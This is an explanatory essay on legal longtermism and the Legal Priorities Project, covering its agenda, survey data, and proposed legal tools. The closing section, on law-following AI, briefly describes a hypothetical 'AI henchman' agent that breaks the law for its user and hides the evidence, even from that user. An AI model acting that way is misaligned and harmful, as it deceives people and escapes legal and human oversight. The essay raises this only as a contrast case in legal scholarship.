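# Legal longtermism: the case for using law to reduce existential risk

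## What is legal longtermism, and why did its authors think law was neglected?

Legal longtermism is the set of views holding that law and legal institutions should protect the far future, including people who will live centuries from now. It builds on longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that making the long-run future go well deserves particular moral concern. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a small research group, developed the legal version from 2020. Two of its founders, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, defined it this way in an essay for Verfassungsblog, *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022). The group also concluded that legal scholars should spend far more time on threats to humanity's survival.

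Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, break the usual case for longtermism into three claims. The first is that people in the distant future matter morally, and their lives count no less for coming later. The second is that there may be vast numbers of them, and the third is that people alive today can sometimes predictably change how things go for them. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 for each person now alive. Their estimates rise to between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴⁵ if they allow even a small chance of people settling other star systems or of digital minds. Schmidt and Barrett would take such numbers with "a heavy grain of salt", but the argument only requires that future people greatly outnumber present ones.

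Extinction is the surest way to lose that future, so longtermists pay special attention to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dictatorship. In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024), a three-year study of lawyers who work on these risks, gives Ord's breakdown: one in ten for AI that humans fail to align with their interests, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. These are one person's best guesses, and MacAskill's guess for the total is lower, probably under one percent.

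The Legal Priorities Project (LPP), now called the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), grew out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and explicit reasoning, how to do the most good with their money and time. LPP's public announcement, from August 2020, traces the idea for the project to the autumn of 2018. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI's account of itself, says Winter and Martínez launched the project in 2019 with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett. Winter, who led it, taught law at ITAM in Mexico and had a post at Harvard.

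### The argument of the 2021 research agenda

The founders called their field legal priorities research and split it into two levels. At the meta-level, researchers ask which problems legal scholars should work on. At the object level, they do legal research on those problems. In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter said the group wanted to find the world's biggest problems and use law to work on them, and had no special interest in the biggest problems within law. He also separated prioritising from longtermism. A scholar could rank topics by their effect on people alive today and still do legal priorities research, as long as they were open about their assumptions.

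The group published its agenda in January 2021, as *Legal Priorities Research*, by Winter, Schuett and colleagues. Pieced together from its abstract, Winter's interview and Bliss's citations, the argument runs like this:

1. People who will live in the future matter morally, and there may be very many of them.
2. Some risks could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.
3. Law shapes how societies handle those risks.
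4. Legal scholars rarely choose their topics by importance, and few of them study these risks.
5. So additional legal work on these risks has high value.

The conclusion follows only if the work of legal scholars can change the law, or at least what officials do with it. The test that LPP adopted from effective altruism covers this under tractability (how much extra effort would achieve). It also scores a cause on importance (how many people it affects, and how badly) and neglectedness (how little attention it already gets). Neglectedness matters because the hundredth article on a question usually adds less than the first and would probably have been written by somebody else anyway.

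Bliss watched LPP apply the test. Early in the fieldwork, LPP concentrated on engineered pandemics because they could kill on a huge scale, governments were paying little attention, and litigation over unsafe laboratory practices looked like a workable tool. It rated AI as very important and neglected too, but less tractable, a judgement it later revised. The test can mislead, since people may have neglected a problem because they could see nothing useful to do about it. LPP's early caution about AI suggests that its members knew this.

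The agenda's four focus areas were AI, synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms, including dangerous ones), institutional design, and meta-research (research on research itself). It put space governance and animal law in a second tier, for "further engagement". Five months earlier, the founders had also named extreme climate risk as a focus area, but by January it was no longer on the list. They were also hesitant about nuclear security because they thought it might be less neglected than their other candidates.

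According to Bliss, the agenda grounded the protection of future generations mainly in utilitarianism, the view that morality is about maximising well-being, but also appealed to duty-based and virtue-based ethics. Some philosophers would still reject the first premise. On one family of views, bringing happy people into existence is neither good nor bad, so extinction loses much of its special weight. But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. Schmidt and Barrett cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most measures against extinction would pass the ordinary cost-benefit standards of rich countries even if governments counted only present people. A reader who rejects longtermism can therefore still want lawyers to work on pandemics, but would lack the longtermist reason to put that work ahead of nearly everything else.

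### Does law shape the long run?

The best support for the third premise comes from philosophers rather than lawyers. Schmidt and Barrett defend "institutional longtermism", the view that anyone evaluating institutions, including laws, should often give significant weight to their expected long-term effects. They suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individual choices.

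Part of their reasoning is empirical. States have far more resources than any donor; the US federal budget for 2022 was about $6 trillion. Good institutions also help with many problems at once, so a competent government copes better with both pandemics and diplomatic crises. Institutions tend to last because earlier rules constrain later ones, and new technology could make them last longer. For instance, AI surveillance could keep a dictatorship in power for a very long time.

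Persistence is the shakiest of these. Schmidt and Barrett point to the US Constitution, which still constrains American politics, but it is an outlier. Hear This Idea's notes on the Winter interview put the average lifespan of a constitution at 16 years. A short-lived law can still have a lasting effect on extinction risk, though. If a safety rule prevents a catastrophe in its tenth year, a later parliament can't undo that by repealing the rule. But if the yearly risk of extinction stays high, surviving one danger gives humanity only a little time before the next. Schmidt and Barrett concede that expecting effects over millions of years requires believing that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall to a very low level. The case for effects over a few thousand years can rest on weaker assumptions.

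The other part of their reasoning is that standard objections to a duty to do good are weaker for institutions than for individuals. Institutions exist partly to solve problems that no individual can solve alone. A demand that would take over a person's whole life is less troubling when it falls on a ministry. People may favour their own friends and family, but legislators are not supposed to. The fourth objection is that simple expected-value reasoning can lead to choosing long shots, which many people find fanatical. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is worth 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 lives, so it is better than saving a hundred for certain. An individual donor to AI safety may face a bet of roughly this kind. A government usually has a much better chance of making a difference, so it can often act for the long term without accepting such bets.

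Schmidt and Barrett have become more cautious about this argument. In the first version, *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) wrote that the case "is more robust" for institutions; a year later they wrote that it "may be". They also conceded in 2022 that the worries about tiny chances and heavy demands might return for individuals who try to shape institutions, as LPP's members do. About a dozen people attended the group's meetings when Bliss sat in, and a dozen lawyers are unlikely to sway a legislature, however much the legislature could then do. In the later version, Schmidt and Barrett say they are not advising individual longtermists to work on institutions instead of something else. Their argument is a reason to think law matters for the far future, but it doesn't settle whether writing about law is a good way to help.

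### What had legal scholars neglected?

Prominent legal scholars had already written about catastrophe. Richard Posner, a judge and one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Cass Sunstein, a scholar of regulation, followed with *Worst-Case Scenarios* in 2007 and *Averting Catastrophe* in 2021. Bliss describes them as the two most-cited scholars in American legal academia, which makes it hard to call the subject obscure, but argues that neither connected this work to the research literature on existential risk. This is a weaker form of neglect than it may sound, because Bliss draws on both for the psychology of the problem, citing Sunstein on why people feel little about disasters without precedent and Posner on how irresponsible doomsday predictions lead others to dismiss real dangers. The material existed, but it lacked followers,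 or at least an organised group of them.

Lawyers had also already considered future generations. Sweden amended its constitution in 1974 to protect the environment with later generations in mind, and UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards them in 1997. Environmental lawyers have long debated intergenerational equity, the principle that each generation owes fair treatment to the next. Their literature also covers institutions. Lawrence (2022), for example, compares the arguments for representing future people with those for representing nature, using cases such as the Welsh Commissioner for Future Generations. About a third of the constitutions in force mention future generations, according to a count that Martínez and Winter cite in their Verfassungsblog essay.

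Most of those clauses, however, tie future people to the environment (62%) or to natural resources (35%), and only 22% mention them on their own. Duties to pass on clean rivers and a stable climate presuppose that someone will be there to receive them, so they fit extinction badly. As Schmidt and Barrett ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" Law that developed around pollution and resource use was also unlikely to cover engineered viruses or AI. The neglect claim looks right on these subjects. In 2024, Bliss still described LPP as the only legal organisation in the world focused on existential risk. Bliss is sympathetic to LPP, having gone from observing it to joining its strategy discussions, but another such organisation would be easy to name if there were one.

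*Legal Priorities Research* sometimes relies on a weaker form of the claim that law is neglected. It notes that very few people work on animal law from a longtermist perspective, and very few on longtermism from a multi-species perspective. This is no doubt true, but very few people work at the intersection of almost any two specialisms, so their scarcity is not much evidence that the work would be valuable.

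Direct evidence is hard to find for the other half of the fourth premise, that legal scholars rarely choose topics by importance. Bliss cites a 2008 study by Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14% of public interest law organisations went through extensive formal processes when deciding what to do, but these are practising organisations, not professors. The American publishing system provides some indirect evidence about professors. The Unjournal, a group that organises public reviews of research, reports that students with about two years of legal training choose most of the articles in the top-ranked law journals, that authors can submit to 50 or 100 journals at once, and that an editor may read no further than the abstract or introduction. Scholars in that system have good reason to consider what will attract a student editor's attention, but nothing in the process requires anyone to consider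 whether a topic matters most for the world.

### How an article can become law

The argument also assumes that scholarship can change law. The Unjournal lists several ways this can happen. Judges read and cite articles, and students learn ideas in class that they argue in court years later or use in policy jobs. Its main example is "The Right to Privacy", which two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890.

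Warren and Brandeis wanted protection against intrusive newspapers, and they looked for it in tort law, which lets people sue for private wrongs. Garrow (2001) points out that the legal scholar Thomas Cooley had coined the phrase "right to be let alone" in 1888, and that the journalist E. L. Godkin had publicly invoked a right to privacy five months before their article appeared. But lawyers took up Warren and Brandeis's version. Some states passed statutes that let people sue, and in others the courts created the right themselves. Georgia's supreme court, for example, allowed a claim by a man whose picture had appeared in a newspaper advertisement without his consent.

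The idea then moved into constitutional law. Brandeis became a Supreme Court justice and, as Annenberg Classroom recounts, asserted a right to privacy in a 1928 dissent. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Court struck down a state ban on the use of contraceptives, and the Supreme Court Historical Society identifies the case as the Court's first recognition of a constitutional right to privacy. Even Justice Black, who dissented, credited Warren and Brandeis's article with much of the state law on privacy, though he complained that his colleagues had turned a phrase from a discussion of tort law into a constitutional rule.

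This shows that scholarship can become law, but it is less encouraging as a model for LPP. *Griswold* came 75 years after the article, which is most of the century over which Ord puts the risk at one in six. One of the article's authors also ended up on the Supreme Court, which is not a strategy others can copy. The two men probably did not plan the outcome, either. *The Right of Privacy*, a *Michigan Law Review* article on *Griswold*, presumes that they did not foresee constitutional protection, though Annenberg Classroom says they already applied the "right to be let alone" to government intrusion. The example is also famous because it worked, so it is poor evidence of how often legal scholarship changes the law.

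Law on existential risk also cannot grow the way privacy law did, case by case, as injured people went to court and judges adjusted the rules. Nobody can sue after an extinction, and, as Bliss notes, a society cannot learn by trial and error from an event it does not survive. Scholars who want law to prevent extinction have to persuade somebody to act before the injury.

In the interview, Winter described a quicker kind of legal scholarship, which studies how existing laws apply to new technologies. Laws are abstract and apply to situations that their drafters never imagined, so they may cover a new technology even if no statute mentions it. Winter supposed that every jurisdiction has some general rules on the safe development of technologies. A scholar can work out now how those rules apply to an AI developer or a laboratory, and a court or regulator can use the answer without waiting for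 a new right to mature. LPP itself did not wait for the law reviews and turned towards advising policymakers on new legislation and regulation in its second year, according to Bliss.

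## Do legal scholars and the public agree that law should protect the far future?

Longtermists have often assumed that few people share their principles and that their first job is to persuade policymakers. Martínez and Winter tested this with separate surveys of legal academics and the American public. Both groups wanted the law to do far more for future generations than they thought it does now. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism is "common sense" and a "democratic mandate". But they had asked respondents about a much milder idea than the one behind LPP's research agenda, and their questions didn't require anyone to give something up for it.

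### How much protection do people want?

The first survey, *Protecting Future Generations*, covered 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. LPP published it as a working paper in August 2021. According to a summary by Riley Harris, 88.6% of respondents were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal.

The second survey, *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021), came out that November in the journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. Martínez and Winter recruited 1,069 US adults through the "representative sample" option of Prolific, an online platform where people sign up to take part in research. Such a panel has no response rate in the usual sense. Eight people failed an attention check (a simple multiplication problem), which left 1,061. The survey was mainly about AI systems that can feel pleasure and pain, but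 two of its eight comparison groups were people in the near future and people in the far future.

Both surveys asked respondents to rate from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of each group, and how much it should. For the American respondents, 0 meant "not at all" and 100 meant "as much as possible". Their mean answers were as follows.

| Group | Current | Desired | Difference | Desired ÷ current |
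|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 61.89 | 93.65 | 31.76 | 1.5 |
| The environment | 40.38 | 84.80 | 44.42 | 2.1 |
| Non-human animals | 40.75 | 73.00 | 32.25 | 1.8 |
| People not yet born, up to 100 years from now | 34.42 | 70.03 | 35.61 | 2.0 |
| People outside the country | 38.57 | 67.75 | 29.18 | 1.8 |
| Unions | 50.16 | 67.74 | 17.58 | 1.4 |
| People more than 100 years from now | 24.87 | 63.03 | 38.16 | 2.5 |
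| Sentient AI | 23.78 | 49.95 | 26.17 | 2.1 |
| Corporations | 79.70 | 48.05 | −31.65 | 0.6 |

For people living more than 100 years from now, the public's desired level of legal protection is 63.03 points and the current level is 24.87, a gap of 38.16 points. The desired level is about 2.5 times the current one. Winter told Hear This Idea that among the academics it was about three times. Both groups would give far-future people roughly the protection they think people alive today already get.

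Martínez and Winter write in the essay that the gap between desired and perceived legal protection is larger for far-future people than for any other group. This is true when the gap is measured as a ratio, but a ratio can easily be large when the starting figure is low. Measured in points, the American public saw a larger gap for the environment (44.42). Far-future people ranked seventh of the nine groups in desired protection, just below unions.

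The respondents also wanted less protection for people the further off they live. The American ratings fall from 93.65 for people in the country to 70.03 and then 63.03 for those further off. Winter reported the same pattern among the academics, who rated protection for people living now, within 25 years, in 25 to 100 years and after that. The protection they wanted fell less steeply than the protection they thought the law provides. These ratings don't refute longtermism's starting claim that lives count no less for coming later, since someone could accept it and still think that courts are better at protecting people who already exist. But the ratings hardly show that people endorse the claim either.

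### Do legal academics think law can do it?

Martínez and Winter also asked the academics whether there are feasible, predictable legal mechanisms for influencing the future. 74.5% agreed that there are for the long-term future (at least 100 years from now), and 40.9% agreed for the very long-term future (at least 1,000 years from now), which was more than the share who disagreed. Martínez and Winter found both figures striking because many longtermists worry that nobody can foresee the distant effects of an action, or that the effects fade out.

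A post republished by the Environmental Law Institute breaks the answers down by area of law, counting everyone who agreed at least "somewhat". Agreement was highest for environmental law, at 86% for the long-term future and 55% for the very long-term future. It was 82% and 43% for constitutional law, and lowest for criminal law, at 63% and 32%.

These answers are inconsistent. Anyone who thinks environmental law can influence the far future should also think that law can, yet environmental law scored 11 points higher than law as a whole at 100 years and 14 points higher at 1,000. Constitutional, property and international law scored higher too. Winter called this one of the survey's funniest results and suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific claim more likely than a general one that follows from it. Harris suggests more charitably that the abstract question led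 the experts to underestimate law. On either reading, a change of wording moved the answers by more than ten points, so the 74.5% figure is only a rough estimate.

The academics' confidence also varied with the risk. They were most confident about climate change (84%), followed by animal welfare (78%), space governance and global poverty (74% each), nuclear war (66%), synthetic biology (65%) and AI (56%). They therefore expected least from law on LPP's two main risks, synthetic biology and AI. Winter explained that people know much more about how to limit climate change than about how to align AI. A majority still agreed about AI, but they answered in 2021 or earlier, and the subject is changing quickly.

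None of this shows that law can influence the far future. Law professors know what the law says and how it has changed, but forecasting its effects a century ahead is a different skill. Martínez and Winter themselves name the conjunction fallacy and availability bias (judging by the examples that come most easily to mind) as reasons to doubt the academics' estimates, and suggest surveying professional forecasters instead. Harris notes that Roman law still influences many legal systems, which gives the optimists some support. But Roman jurists were not trying to shape modern Europe, and the survey question was about predictable effects.

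### Who should be able to sue?

Support was weaker for a specific legal power, standing, which is the right to bring a claim before a court. Among the academics, 68% thought existing law offers a reasonable basis for giving standing to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% thought so for people living after that. The figures were 74% for the environment and 99% for people inside the jurisdiction. Harris points out that there may be equally good legal arguments on the other side.

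The American public answered a different question, whether each group should have the right to sue in at least some cases. Only 41.4% said yes or leaned that way for far-future people, compared with 66.7% for corporations. The rest were not all opposed, since they include people who gave answers such as "it depends". About 62% accepted that far-future people include at least some "persons", so many respondents seem willing to recognise these people without letting anyone sue for them.

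This matters for the "democratic mandate". Martínez and Winter observe that most people wanted more protection for sentient AI but did not endorse giving it standing or personhood, and infer that the protection should come by other means. The same reasoning would count against lawsuits on behalf of future generations, at least for anyone who thinks law should follow public opinion.

### Is legal longtermism "common sense"?

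The same survey's results on sentient AI are a good test of the phrase. Respondents wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had, and Martínez and Winter found that this ratio did not differ significantly from the one for far-future people. Support for standing was low in both cases, at 34.9% for AI. Yet Martínez and Winter took the AI results to mean that the public, on the whole, does not favour protecting AI by law. Far-future people did score higher, by 13 points on desired protection and by much more on personhood, so a somewhat more favourable reading is fair. But the difference hardly seems enough to call lukewarm public support a mandate.

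The larger problem is that respondents could raise the ratings without giving anything up. They raised them for eight of the nine groups, and the average across all nine went from about 44 to about 69. They did not have to say who would pay for this, or what the law should do when two groups' interests conflict. A voter who gives future people 63 out of 100 may still oppose protecting them through a tax or a ban on a useful technology.

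Martínez and Winter partly anticipate this. They claim support only "on an abstract level", and say that the next task is to turn the principles into policy. In their view, people have a real preference for protecting the future, but biases can interfere with it, including present bias (overvaluing immediate rewards) and scope insensitivity (failing to care more about a problem when it is much bigger). A sceptic would say that if people abandon a preference whenever it requires a sacrifice, the preference was weak. Both accounts predict high ratings and little action, so the ratings don't show which is right.

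Better evidence would come from making people choose between present and future people, and here the findings are mixed. Schubert, Caviola and colleagues (2025) write in *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism* that it is well known from psychological research that people prioritise improving the lives of present people over those of future people. In one of their studies, people who favoured compatriots over foreigners were also more likely to favour present people over future ones.

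On the other side, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), a Cambridge University Press handbook chapter, surveyed 2,938 laypeople in ten countries (Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States). Participants widely supported more legal protection for future people. They also supported personhood and standing for some future people, a more favorable result on standing than that of the 2021 US survey. In some, but not all, scenarios about national and international lawmaking, they put the interests of future people ahead of those of present people. This last finding is the best reply so far to the complaint about trade-offs, though the scenarios were hypothetical.

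The study also gives decent support to Martínez and Winter's (2023) claim, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, that experts and laypeople endorse the principles regardless of gender, culture or politics. It covered ten countries on six continents, but not China or India, where about a third of humanity lives.

Another weakness of the academics' survey is that the people who answered may differ from those who did not. A professor who already cares about future generations is probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. Martínez and Winter reply that the results were similar across age, gender, politics, country and type of legal training. That helps if, say, older professors were less likely to respond, but not if uninterested professors of every age ignored the survey. The political comparison also relies on a small group, since at most about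 100 of the 516 respondents were not liberal. Harris mentions that respondents living in Asia answered some questions differently. The American survey is more reassuring about politics, because the main pattern appeared among both liberals and conservatives.

Even if every rating were sincere and representative, the ratings would support only a modest version of legal longtermism. The far-future category began 100 years from now, and many respondents may have been thinking of their great-grandchildren. *The Intuitive Appeal* is now a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, whose editors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), describe planning for decades or perhaps a century as familiar and distinguish it from longtermism, which covers thousands or even millions of years. The rating questions also concerned the welfare of people who *will* exist. Someone could answer 100 and have no view on how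 much the law should do to make sure that anyone exists at all, which was LPP's main concern.

"Common sense" is a reasonable description of legal longtermism as Martínez and Winter broadly define it. The two surveys don't support using the phrase for the stronger view that existential risk should come before most other problems, because respondents didn't have to rank it against anything. "Democratic mandate" is wrong on either definition. Martínez and Winter were more careful in their earlier paper, where they drew lessons for policy only on the condition that lay attitudes should inform the law, and noted that scholars disagree about whether they should.

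### What have states written down?

Martínez and Winter also point to constitutions as a sign that policymakers are coming to share these principles. They understate their case by saying that "roughly one-third" mention future generations. Their source, Araújo and Koessler's LPP working paper *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), found such references in 81 of 196 constitutions as of 2021, or 41%. The share is higher in the EU, where 15 of 27 members are committed to protecting future generations, according to JESC (2025), a Jesuit policy centre in Brussels.

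But many countries adopted these clauses for reasons that had little to do with longtermism. In a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Araújo and Koessler trace the trend to the early 1990s, when many African and formerly communist countries were writing new constitutions. Drafters borrowed the universal language of human rights treaties, partly to show the rest of the world that they shared its commitments. Outside pressure also contributed. For example, the International Monetary Fund urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations.

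The wording has become stronger since then. Before 1990, most references were in preambles, which usually contain only declarations, while most of today's impose duties on the state. Enforcement has been slower. Courts have considered the interests of future generations when ruling on the rights of living people, but as of 2022 Araújo and Koessler knew of no case in which a court had enforced a constitution's explicit recognition of future generations as rights-holders. Some governments have not even set up the bodies their constitutions describe. Winter gave the examples of Nigeria and South Sudan, which never created the funds their constitutions provided for.

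## What legal tools have been proposed, and could they work?

Courts have been reluctant to recognize future generations as having enforceable rights, but they could protect future generations without doing so. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz and LPP's Christoph Winter proposed one way in their 2022 Verfassungsblog article, *In Dubio Pro Futura* (roughly, "when in doubt, for the future"). They argue that when the law leaves several equally acceptable answers to a case, the court should choose the one that best serves humanity's long-term interests.

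### Breaking ties in favour of the future

A court would use the futura rule only as a tie-breaker, when the ordinary law left more than one possible answer. Legal systems already have rules for doubtful cases. German criminal courts must find for the defendant if the facts remain in doubt, and US courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Bublitz and Winter would have courts apply their rule after these, so it would never override them.

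Suppose a statute requires "adequate" precautions for dangerous experiments, and a laboratory argues that this doesn't cover its work on making viruses more transmissible. The judge considers the wording, the precedents and the statute's purpose, and finds the two readings equally good. Under the futura rule, the laboratory loses. The rule lowers its chance of winning, but Bublitz and Winter would say that it takes away no right, because the laboratory was only ever entitled to an acceptable answer.

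One objection is that judges would be deciding cases on grounds that no legislature has enacted. Bublitz and Winter reply that this already happens. When the law doesn't settle a case, something else has to, and they point to studies suggesting that judges' politics, their biases and even the time of day can affect rulings. They would rather have a public rule, and they defend this one partly on the democratic ground that today's decisions affect future people, who have no vote.

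This is a decent reply, but it assumes that judges will recognise a tie when they have one. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that every legal question has a single right answer, and a judge who agrees with him will never use the rule. Bublitz and Winter answer that legal practice widely accepts indeterminacy. Even if it does, accepting that ties exist is easier than declaring one in a particular case after arguing at length for one side. Judges who worry about the future might also find more ties than judges who don't, and then the judge's politics would matter as much as before.

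A court also has to know which answer is better for the future. On climate change, Bublitz and Winter would have the court follow bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and they suggest that a council on catastrophic risk could advise courts later. They name no existing body for AI, where a ruling that slows one developer might help a more careless competitor. The rule therefore looks most usable on climate change, which was not one of the focus areas in LPP's 2021 agenda.

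### When may a court rule on the future at all?

A tie-breaker only helps if a court will hear the case. Daniel Bertram, who wrote a chapter on extreme climate change for LPP's agenda, considers when a court should do so in Verfassungsblog's *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (2022). He argues that judges should generally not speculate about distant scenarios, because elected politicians or specialised institutions are better placed to deal with them. He makes an exception to preserve democratic choice. A court may take the case if the claimants can plausibly show a threat to basic political rights, or to the institutions that make democratic decisions possible. They would still have to prove their case at trial, probably to a higher standard.

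Bertram prefers this to a wider test suggested by the legal scholar Bridget Lewis, under which a court could step in whenever present conduct has "power or control" over future rights. Almost anything a state does could meet that test. Bertram gives the example of a government that fails to prepare for pandemics. That failure will probably affect many people's rights when the next pandemic arrives, but Bertram doesn't think this is enough for a court to intervene.

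The example shows that Bertram's condition is broader than it looks. A pandemic that killed most of a country's people would wreck its elections, and extinction would end democratic choice for good. The worst risks therefore easily meet the condition, if claimants can show that they are plausible. It mainly excludes serious harms that leave people free to govern themselves, which is roughly where a longtermist would draw the line.

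Courts in two climate cases took different views of their role. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government over its support for fossil fuels and asked the courts to make it draw up a plan to phase out emissions. A federal appeals court dismissed the case 2–1 in January 2020. The majority accepted that climate change was already harming some of the plaintiffs, but held that they lacked standing because no court had the power to order and supervise the remedy they wanted.

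By contrast, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2021 that the country's climate statute, which set emission limits up to 2030, did not specify later reductions in enough detail. The court reasoned that if Germany used up most of its remaining emissions budget by 2030, the later cuts would have to be so drastic that they would endanger almost every freedom the constitution protects. It ordered the legislature to specify the later reductions but let it choose the figures. Within months, parliament moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

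This is close to Bertram's idea, although the German court protected freedom in general and not only political choice. Bertram also sees an echo of Lewis's test in the ruling. The size of the remedy probably mattered as well, since the German court asked the legislature to finish a law, while the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted judges to oversee a change in national energy policy. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog makes a similar distinction. It says that rulings enforcing a bare minimum of human rights are compatible with the separation of powers, but that a Nepali ruling requiring the government to introduce a particular law is likely to be criticized.

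The futura rule would not have changed the outcome in *Juliana*, because it applies only where judges find the law indeterminate, and the majority thought the law required dismissal. The law may still have been indeterminate, since one of the three judges thought that the plaintiffs had standing, and Bublitz and Winter expect reasonable judges to disagree in such cases.

Neither case is a close model for the risks that concerned LPP most. The German complainants were alive, and the court protected their own freedom later in life. The Americans could point to harm that had already begun. Someone suing today over a possible AI catastrophe can show much less, and an American court might reject the case before considering a remedy.

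### Counting catastrophes before they happen

Regulators can act without waiting for someone to bring a claim. Before adopting a rule, agencies in many countries carry out a cost-benefit analysis, which can easily give catastrophes little weight or omit them. Discounting reduces the value assigned to later benefits. At a rate of 3% a year, preventing $1 billion of damage a century from now counts as only about $52 million today. Analysts may also leave out a risk because nobody can estimate its probability.

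In 2022, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) ran a writing competition on how to fix this, with prizes of up to $30,000. The judges included a retired senior economist from the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Alasdair Phillips-Robins won with "Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis", which grew out of a summer fellowship at LPP. Second prizes went to Daniel Farber for "Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis" and to Michael Livermore for "Catastrophic Risk Review".

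The main difficulty is uncertainty. An agency can justify almost any rule by multiplying an enormous loss by a largely made-up probability. But leaving the risk out amounts to setting its probability at zero, which is also a guess. A common way around this is to calculate how much a rule would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe to justify its cost. Suppose a laboratory safety rule costs $1 billion and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of that pandemic by 1 in 10,000. Officials then don't need an exact probability, and can instead judge whether the reduction is likely to be larger or smaller than that.

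This works less well as the stakes grow. If the loss is a thousand times larger, because the analysis includes generations who would never be born, the break-even point falls to 1 in 10 million. Hardly anyone could say with confidence that a rule falls short of that, so nearly every rule would pass and the analysis would no longer separate good rules from bad ones. LPP seems to have recognized at least the political side of this problem. In its review of 2022, it separated which laws are best on longtermist grounds from how to argue for them, and for the second it cited Thornley and Shulman's advice to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

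This proposal requires the least change of those for courts and regulators. Governments already do the analysis, and it has support from both parties in the United States. However, it only improves decisions about proposed rules and can't make an agency propose one. LPP also admitted that the competition might have less impact than it had hoped because of timing and coordination problems.

### Judging a law by its most important case

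Cost-benefit analysis normally adds up a law's effects across everything it touches. LPP suggested a shortcut, the Most Important Case Hypothesis, which holds that most of a law's net effect on society may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important cases rather than on how well it works on average. A "case" here is any situation in which the law makes a difference, whether or not it reaches a court. For example, a strict building code usually just makes houses more expensive, but the harm it prevents in one earthquake can justify the expense.

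A law that makes a disaster less likely can be worth more than one that brings everyday benefits, but a legislature that looked only at everyday results would choose the second. In an invented example, Law A gains 1 unit of value in each of 10,000 ordinary cases, or 10,000 units in total. Law B does nothing in ordinary cases, but it cuts the chance of a disaster that would destroy a billion units of value by 1 in 10,000. Its expected gain is 1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000 units, ten times as much as Law A's.

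Now suppose that the forecasters overstated Law B's effect twentyfold. The true reduction is then 1 in 200,000, the expected gain is 5,000 units, and Law A is better. The error would be hard to notice, because nobody can check from experience whether a law has cut a risk by 1 in 10,000 or by 1 in 200,000. A legislature can, however, count Law A's results after a few years.

It may also be uncertain whether a law would lower the risk or raise it. Suppose Law B has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain is then 55,000 − 45,000 = 10,000 units, the same as Law A's. For a safety law that might push dangerous research into a less careful country, 55% confidence doesn't seem absurdly low.

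LPP called its definition tentative and accepted that the hypothesis might fail entirely. It wanted to work with forecasters, and to study how judges and ordinary people would understand terms like "existential risk" before lawmakers put them in a statute. If people read a term too loosely, for example, the drafters could specify a minimum level of harm. LPP expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis. That seems right, because the hypothesis justifies asking how a law would perform in a disaster but doesn't justify ignoring its effects at other times.

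LPP also planned an experiment in which Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski would give real judges the same cases about catastrophic risks, including pandemics, AI and climate change, but have different groups apply different laws. They also wanted to see how often judges would overrule the executive. An experiment like this could show whether the futura rule changes how judges decide cases, by comparing judges who have the rule with judges who don't. LPP described the plan in its review of 2022, but no results appear to have come out since. Even good results would only show how judges rule on hypothetical cases, not whether those rulings would make a disaster less likely.

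### AI agents that refuse to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe, another of LPP's founders, argued in *Law-Following AI*, a 2022 series of posts, that making AI systems follow laws would be a worthwhile way to improve AI's long-term future. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in full in a *Fordham Law Review* article, also titled *Law-Following AI*. They focus on AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They propose that the law impose duties on these agents directly, without giving them rights, and require developers to design them to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them.

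The alternative is what they call an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the user more harm than good. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Making users liable for what their agents do would discourage some crimes, but a capable henchman could hide the evidence. It could even hide a crime from its own user, who could then honestly deny knowing about it.

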